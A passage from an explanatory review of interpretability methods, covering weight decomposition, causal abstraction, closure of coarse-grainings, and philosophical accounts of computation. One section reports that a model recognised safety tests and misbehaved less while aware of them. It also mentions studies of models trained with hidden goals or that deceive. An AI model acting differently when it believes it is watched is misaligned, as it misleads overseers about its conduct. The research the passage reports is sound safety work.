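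VPD works on weight matrices, tables of weights that turn one list of activations into another. It splits each matrix into parts that each measure the input along one direction and write the result along another. A matrix can usually be split in many ways. For example, a matrix that passes on two numbers unchanged could have one part for each number. Alternatively, one part could write the average of the two numbers in both places, and another could add half their difference to the first place and subtract it from the second. For the input (5, 0), these parts write (2.5, 2.5) and (2.5, −2.5), which add up to (5, 0). If only one number is ever active at a time, one part per number is better, because each input then needs only one part.

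A separate network estimates which parts the language model needs at each position in a text. It gives every part a score from 0 (VPD should be able to remove it) to 1 (it has to stay). Training pushes these scores down. It also removes low-scoring parts, wholly or partly, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. The loss goes up if the language model's predictions change. Another penalty discourages parts that are needed very often, since these may be doing several unrelated jobs.

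Because VPD tests many combinations of components, it rules out decompositions that reproduce the network's predictions but don't explain how it works. For example, one could invent a component for each training text that produces the right predictions for that text, then add one more component to make the total match the original weights. Keeping only the matching component would reproduce the predictions for each text, but these components would fail VPD's test because leaving in some of the others would make the predictions wrong.

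Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 needed at each position. In separate runs, they varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. VPD therefore seems to avoid the splitting they found in transcoders.

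Many of the parts had recognisable roles. Attention layers contain several parallel units called heads, which researchers usually study one at a time. A pair of parts in one layer made several heads attend to recent words, especially the previous one. When the researchers removed one of the pair, this attention fell sharply. Someone studying each head separately could easily have missed that the heads share this mechanism.

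However, the decomposition loses a lot of the model's performance. Using only the parts marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal changed the predictions drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues think they can improve on these results, but they don't aim for perfect robustness, because a thorough search can exploit small accidental interactions.

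They also tried to repair the model by editing a part that was active when it was about to complete an emoticon such as ":)". They changed this part's output so that the model would choose "o" instead. The edit worked, but it also affected other predictions. Conventional training on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. Training on only ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but disturbed the model's other predictions more. The researchers deliberately picked a task that involved few parts, so this is only a promising demonstration.

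### Returning to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried to make weight decomposition work on larger models by combining it with a dictionary of activations. Their method, ASPD, learns one sparse list of features that must reconstruct the activations, as in an autoencoder, and also switches the parts of a weight matrix on and off. The active parts must reproduce that matrix's output, so the method doesn't have to measure every part's effect on the model's final predictions.

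The researchers compared ASPD with VPD on one weight matrix in each of three models. In one test, they gave a language model four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In another test, they removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how concentrated the effect was on that feature. The table gives this concentration relative to removing the same number of random parts, so random removal would score 1.

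| Model | Odd one out: VPD | Odd one out: ASPD | Focused removal: VPD | Focused removal: ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

VPD's parts scored no better than chance on interpretability for Gemma and barely better for Qwen, so its success on a small model doesn't automatically carry over to these models. The removal test is less fair to VPD because Cao and colleagues defined the chosen features with a separate sparse autoencoder. A part that matched the network's calculations but not the autoencoder's dictionary would score badly. ASPD lacks VPD's main safeguard against identifying parts that the network doesn't have, which is the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left it out because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests.

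In GPT-2, ASPD recovered parts of the known circuit for sentences about Mary and John, including some that respond to repeated names. Removing one pair from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid the repeated name. As with the supervised dictionaries, already knowing the circuit helped the researchers recognise what they had found.

Weight decomposition still requires data. One reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument remarked that someone could know every weight of a network that separates A from B and still not know what A and B are. VPD and ASPD both use texts to decide how to split the weights, and people interpret the resulting parts by looking at the texts that activate them.

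### Judging a method by what it can do

Google DeepMind's work on autoencoders led its interpretability team to give up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, as the team describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now judges methods mostly by whether they help with concrete tasks related to the safety of advanced AI.

The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations using a given number of active entries. It found these improvements hard to interpret, because a perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error helped in understanding a model. The team learned more from practical tests. It had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders were also of little help in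 removing knowledge from a model. They were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has learned facts about a person or thing.

One of the team's main examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to misbehave in 0% of the tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from an autoencoder. The researchers could therefore correct a misleading test with only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

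*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by an OpenAI researcher, defends the older goal on the grounds that detailed understanding can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. The essay compares this with debugging, where a programmer who prints a few values at a time may misunderstand a program for a long time, while a proper debugger reveals several mistaken assumptions at once. Understanding why a safety method works should also help researchers predict when it will fail on a different kind of model.

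The essay argues that ambitious work can measure its progress. Researchers can replace activations with the values that their descriptions predict and check whether the model still works. On the strictest tests of this kind, every existing method scores zero. The author's group has trained new models with very few connections, in which circuits for simple tasks need only about half a dozen units and attention channels. Earlier researchers' circuit for the sentences about Mary and John included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. But the simpler circuits come from models built to be easy to read, and the group has not yet shown that it can explain existing models in the same way.

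One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the aim is only to answer particular questions more reliably, the commenter saw little difference from the pragmatic approach. Another reader objected that DeepMind's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, asks for practical goals that the most important discoveries could not have met. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that pursuing success on tasks will lead researchers to neglect understanding, because they will keep whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it explains anything.

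The danger depends on the task. Raising a misbehaviour rate from 0% to 8% requires little knowledge of how the model works, but DeepMind's team also recommends tasks that are much closer to tests of understanding. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal had to find it. In another, researchers predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone, then make the change to check. A dictionary could help with either task without matching the model's own distinctions exactly, but an investigator relying on a badly mistaken one would probably make the wrong prediction.

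## How to tell whether a description uses the system's own distinctions

A dictionary of features, a set of weight components and a diagram of logic gates could all describe the same network, so researchers need a way to test whether any of them matches the network's own distinctions. So far, a difference in internal state has counted as one of the system's own distinctions if other parts of the system respond to it in doing the system's work. Two other tests apply to whole descriptions. The first is whether the description's current state is enough to predict its later states, without the details it leaves out. The second is whether changes to the system have the effects the description predicts.

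### Differences that other parts use

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the idea of use in the 1980s as part of a theory of meaning. On her account, a signal's meaning depends on what its users need it to match, not on what usually causes it. One of her examples is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger. Other beavers hear the slap and dive. The slap would still mean danger even if nervous beavers slapped at so many harmless things that most slaps were false alarms, because diving helps a beaver only when there is danger, and that benefit explains why beavers respond to slaps at all.

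On Millikan's account, the microprocessor's transistors that were tuned to pixel brightness did not represent brightness, because no other part of the chip needed them to match it. The account also adds to the plain definition the requirement that the response have a function. Many processors measure their own temperature and slow down when they get hot. Other parts therefore respond to heat, but someone who wants to know how the processor adds can usually ignore it. Which distinctions count depends partly on which of the system's functions the investigator wants to explain.

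Without a requirement of this kind, the test counts too many differences, even ones that never affect the output, such as the difference between redundant states in the four-state machine. For living things, evolution can supply the functions. Training might do so for neural networks, because it favours weights that reduce errors, but researchers rarely know why training produced a particular response.

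### Groupings that predict themselves

A line of a program such as c = a + b gives the same result whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing. In *Software in the natural world* (2024), Rosas, Geiger and colleagues look for the same independence in natural systems. They study coarse-grainings, which group many detailed states into fewer classes, and call a coarse-graining closed if it contains everything that helps to predict its own future.

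The simplest version of the condition compares any two detailed states, x and y, that belong to the same class:

P(next class | x) = P(next class | y)

This has to hold for every possible next class. If it does, someone who knows the present class can't predict the next one any better by learning the exact state.

A counter runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and repeats. The table groups its states in two ways, as odd or even and as low (0 and 1) or high (2 and 3).

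| State | Next state | Odd or even | Low or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | even, then odd | low, then low |
| 1 | 2 | odd, then even | low, then high |
| 2 | 3 | even, then odd | high, then high |
| 3 | 0 | odd, then even | high, then low |

The even/odd grouping is closed because even always leads to odd and odd always leads to even. The low/high grouping is not closed, because low sometimes leads to low and sometimes to high. Only three of the fifteen ways to group the four states are closed. The two besides even/odd are trivial, since one keeps all four states separate and the other puts them all together.

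A system can use a distinction that fails the closure test. If the counter stores its number in binary, as 00, 01, 10 and 11, the right-hand bit records whether the number is odd or even, and the left-hand bit records whether it is low or high. The left-hand bit has its own memory cell, and in a longer counter the next bit would respond to it. It fails the closure test only because it changes when the right-hand bit carries, so its next value can't be predicted from its current value alone.

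Rosas and colleagues' general definition is looser, because it lets the prediction use the whole past of the coarse-graining. They discuss a four-state cycle like this counter. Under their definition, all fifteen groupings of the counter are closed, including low/high. If the counter was high and is now low, it must be at 0, so it will stay low at the next step. If it has been low twice in a row, it must be at 1 and will go high. But keeping this record means tracking all four states, so the grouping doesn't reduce what has to be tracked.

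The test is more informative for larger systems with some randomness. One of Rosas and colleagues' examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If seven of ten molecules are on the left, the left chamber loses one with probability 0.7q and gains one with probability 0.3q. These probabilities are the same whichever seven they are, so the number of molecules on the left is closed.

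Another example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each cell is on or off. The connections store several patterns, and the input to cell j is

hⱼ = p₁ⱼZ₁ + p₂ⱼZ₂ + ...

Here p₁ⱼ is the value of cell j in the first stored pattern, and Z₁ measures how closely the whole network's activity matches that pattern. The cells' next states depend on their current states only through these match scores, one for each stored pattern. A network with thousands of cells and five memories therefore has a closed description in five numbers, none of which is the state of a single cell. But Rosas and colleagues knew the stored patterns, and someone who had only recordings of the cells would have to find them first.

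Closure doesn't pick out a single level. In a random walk through a network of tightly connected neighbourhoods, the walker's current neighbourhood can be closed, and so can the size of that neighbourhood. Pure noise can also be closed, because no amount of detail helps to predict it. To deal with such cases, Rosas and colleagues compare the smallest machines that could generate each level's behaviour. This comparison applies to random processes the idea that behaviour fixes a minimal set of distinctions. Noise needs a machine with only one state, so they treat it as computing nothing.

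*Emergence* (2025), a review, explains one form of closure as the ability to control a system at the large scale without knowing the small-scale details. Rosas and colleagues prove that this form is equivalent to the predictive one, but under their definitions the result guarantees the effects of interventions only if the investigators observe the whole system. They acknowledge that the machines are hard to estimate from data on large systems. Searching through groupings is no easier, since ten states can be grouped in more than 115,000 ways.

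### Intervening before or after summarising

Causal abstraction tests a description by intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. (This is Atticus Geiger, while Bernhard Geiger worked with Rosas.) Their condition is roughly

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

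L is the detailed system and H is the algorithm. The function τ maps each state of L to a state of H, and ω translates an intervention i on L into an intervention ω(i) on H. Applying i and then τ must give the same result as applying τ and then ω(i).

One example is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if the two checks give the same answer. A small neural network does the same task. In its first hidden layer, one unit calculates the first input minus the second and another calculates the second minus the first, with negative results set to zero. If the inputs match, both units are at 0. Otherwise, one is at 1 and the other at 0. Two more units do the same for the last two inputs. In the summary, a pair of inputs therefore counts as matching when its two units are equal.

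If the inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the circuit outputs 0. The network outputs a positive number, which the summary maps to 0. If we replace the activations of the second pair's units with those they would have for the inputs 1 and 1, both units are at 0 and the network's output falls to zero, which the summary maps to 1. The corresponding intervention in the circuit changes "the second pair matches" from no to yes, which also changes the output to 1. The description passes if the summarised network agrees with the circuit after every such swap. The description reduces a network of thirteen variables to seven and leaves out the second hidden layer.

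A description that passes perfectly may not be the only one that does. Geiger and colleagues show that the same circuit can be redescribed with different internal variables. In the original description, one variable records whether the first pair matches and the other records whether the second pair matches. The new description keeps the first variable but replaces the second with the final answer, which the output copies. No information is lost, because the first check and the final answer together determine the second check. But changing the first check while leaving the other internal variable alone changes the output only in the original description. The descriptions don't contradict each other, because the variable left alone is the second check in the original and the final answer in the new one. To choose between the descriptions, an investigator has to decide which interventions count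 as changing just one thing.

### Why a rock might seem to run a program

Causal abstraction is partly an answer to an old problem in defining computation. As Geiger and colleagues recount, early accounts required only that a system's physical states could be mapped to a program's states so that the system's changes follow the program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed such an account in the 1960s, but in 1988 he argued that any ordinary physical system meets this requirement for any program.

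Putnam's argument works for a rock. The rock's temperature and surroundings keep changing, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Suppose someone records its state every second for eight seconds and labels the states 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, in that order. Under these labels, the rock has run the counter's program twice. Other labels would make it run any other program that takes no input. He also argued that if a program does have inputs and outputs, anything with the right behaviour runs it. If so, describing what happens inside a system would add nothing to describing its behaviour.

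David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a program also specifies what would have happened in other circumstances. If the counter had started at 2, it would have gone to 3. The labels don't establish this for the rock, because they cover only the states it actually went through. Chalmers conceded that a rock containing a clock and a dial could meet even this stronger condition for simple programs. He therefore also required that the program's variables correspond to separate parts of the system, and that those parts affect each other as the program specifies. Unlike the rock, a calculator adding 27 and 15 has a separate place for the 2 in 27, and changing that 2 to a 3 changes the total from 42 to 52.

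This is a good answer for rocks, which lack suitable parts. Geiger and colleagues build on it by specifying the required cause-and-effect relations more exactly. But a neural network has thousands of activations that affect each other in complicated ways, and if a researcher can combine them into variables however they like, Putnam's problem returns.

### Fitting almost any algorithm to a network

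In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on how complicated a mapping can be, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that does the task. The proof covers interventions that swap in values from other inputs, like the one in the matching example.

It assumes that the possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can, and that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. It also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that would produce it, that the layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network gives the right answers. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable, though they accept that some networks break them. To check the assumption about different inputs, they ran 1.28 million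 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

A sufficiently complicated mapping can succeed even if the network never calculates the algorithm's variables, roughly because the mapping can calculate them instead. The activations identify the input, so the mapping can recover the input, run the algorithm on it and output the value of any variable. After a swap, it can produce activations that make the network give the output the algorithm requires.

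The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn mappings by training. They scored each mapping by how often the network's output after a swap matched the algorithm's prediction. On a version of the matching task that replaced each 0 or 1 with a list of four numbers, the most complicated mappings scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

They also tested language models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences like those about Mary and John, where the model has to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task. But complicated mappings fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, none of which could do the task. A perfect fit from such a mapping therefore doesn't show that a model is carrying out the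 algorithm.

However, even the complicated mappings scored only about 50% for one algorithm for the matching task, whose internal variable was an exact copy of the first list of numbers. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on just 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, so it could memorise a few cases but not learn a general rule. In practice, then, some descriptions do fail the test when the mappings are limited in size.

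### Several perfect explanations of one small network

Rival explanations can also pass when the mappings are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. One circuit tests whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both conditions hold. Another tests for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and outputs 1 if either is true.

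Because the network was small, Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively. They started with two candidate algorithms and swapped activations to find groups of units that behaved like each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, each in more than one place. They then worked in the opposite order, looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own before trying to interpret the units in each part. They found many such parts, and more than one consistent way to interpret the same part as a set of logic gates.

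Rival explanations are easy to find for a task with two binary inputs. There are only four input combinations, so each unit takes at most four values and the tests have few chances to tell the algorithms apart. A network may also contain more than one working method, as the Othello network seems to. Still, Méloux and colleagues used the standards that researchers apply to larger networks, and a perfect score did not guarantee that an explanation was the only one.

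### Restricting the mappings

The most obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, which Sutter and colleagues tested on networks with known methods. The task was to compare three pairs of items. If p, q and r stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches", the answer is

(p and q) or (q and r) = q and (p or r)

The two sides are always equal, but computing them requires different internal variables. The researchers trained one network to store the variables on the left and another to store those on the right. Linear mappings scored about 100% for the correct algorithm in both networks. For the other algorithm, they scored about 75% in the first network and about 65% in the second. Complicated mappings scored almost perfectly for both algorithms in both networks.

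Simple mappings therefore identified the right algorithm, but the training had forced each variable into its own fixed set of units, where a simple mapping was bound to find it. A network trained without that constraint might store a variable in a more complicated way, and a linear mapping would then miss it. Sutter and colleagues also found cases where a linear mapping scored higher than the network did on the task itself, so even linear mappings may perform part of the computation. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a mapping. Researchers debated the same question about probes without settling it.

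Another check is to test the mapping on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues repeated the language-model experiment, but trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set. Even complicated mappings now failed on the untrained model, while on the trained model a complicated mapping still fitted perfectly and a linear one fitted fairly well. This is strong evidence that the untrained model's earlier perfect scores depended on testing with names used to train the mapping.

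However, the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in whatever the mapping might have memorised, and researchers have to guess what that is. In the original experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training, and the untrained models passed. In the matching task, the test examples were new lists of numbers, and random networks still scored over 80%.

Researchers can also train several networks separately and keep only the descriptions that fit them all. This helps rule out descriptions that fit one training run by chance, but agreement is weak evidence if the mappings are too flexible. When Sutter and colleagues repeated their experiment on five separately trained copies of the largest language model, complicated mappings fitted the algorithm to most of the copies and also to untrained versions. Disagreement is hard to interpret too, because networks can learn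 different methods for the same task, as the clock and pizza networks did.

### Dennett's real patterns

In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard for when a higher-level description picks out something real. A pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. The description may contain errors, as long as the description and its corrections together are still shorter than the list.

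Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A certain arrangement of five squares, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict where a glider will be after 400 steps by moving it 100 squares along the diagonal, instead of applying the rule to every square 400 times. The prediction fails if the glider hits something, but the method saves so much work that Dennett saw no reason to call gliders less real than squares.

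The labels in Putnam's rock example fail this standard. They need a separate entry for every second, so they are no shorter than the record of the rock's states, and they can't predict the ninth second. The standard also gives a reason to count the size of the mapping as part of the description. If the mapping is a large network that itself runs the algorithm, ending with a simple algorithm doesn't make the whole description shorter. Researchers would still have to choose a way to measure size, and that choice could change which of two closely matched descriptions comes out better.

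A real pattern in Dennett's sense isn't necessarily one of the system's own distinctions. For example, if a network's activations inherit a pattern from its inputs, we can use that pattern to record the activations more briefly, even if no later layer responds to it.

Dennett also accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data. One might choose a simple description with many exceptions and the other a more complicated one with fewer. Both could make useful predictions while disagreeing about particular cases, and he thought there might be no further fact about which was right.

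### One explanation or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view of neural networks. They hold that a network's internal structure contains exactly one explanation of its behaviour for a given range of inputs, and that researchers should try to extract it. On their account, matching the network's outputs is not enough to make a proposed explanation faithful. It is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

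Their standard would rule out the claim that a language model adds by carrying digits if its activations contained no carry. It helps less with Sutter and colleagues' result, because comparing an algorithm's steps with activations requires a mapping between them, and a flexible enough mapping can make almost any algorithm match. They also call it a conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn, so even if there is one correct explanation, it could be one that nobody can follow.

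Pluralists think different questions need different descriptions. For the gas, the number of molecules in each chamber is enough to predict how full the chambers will be, but tracking a particular molecule takes more detail. An engineer replacing a faulty memory cell in a calculator needs a description in bits, while one correcting the addition routine needs a description in digits and carries. If different circuits in a network respond to different distinctions in the same activations, no single set of distinctions will suit every question about the network.

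Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, build the investigator's purpose into their definition. By their definition, someone has reverse-engineered a system if they have a short description from which they can work out the smallest set of interventions that would produce a desired behaviour. The length limit rules out storing a copy of the system, and requiring the smallest set of interventions rules out replacing the whole system with one that already behaves as desired. The definition suits medicine, where a doctor might want to reduce an addiction by stimulating as few places in the brain as possible. A description good enough for this purpose might be useless for another.

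Gurushankar and Grover prove that no computer program can meet this standard for every system and every desired behaviour, but they also give examples of simple systems where people can meet it.

Pluralism is most convincing when the descriptions fit together. Odd/even is a coarser version of the full counter, and the two sets of variables for the matching circuit translate into each other exactly. Pluralism doesn't solve the problem Méloux and colleagues found, because their rival explanations of XOR concerned the same behaviour at the same level of detail. If two such explanations predict different results for some intervention, researchers can carry it out and reject at least one. If they predict the same results for every possible intervention, they may differ only in wording. In practice, researchers test a small share of the possible interventions, so they need to look for those where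 the predictions differ.
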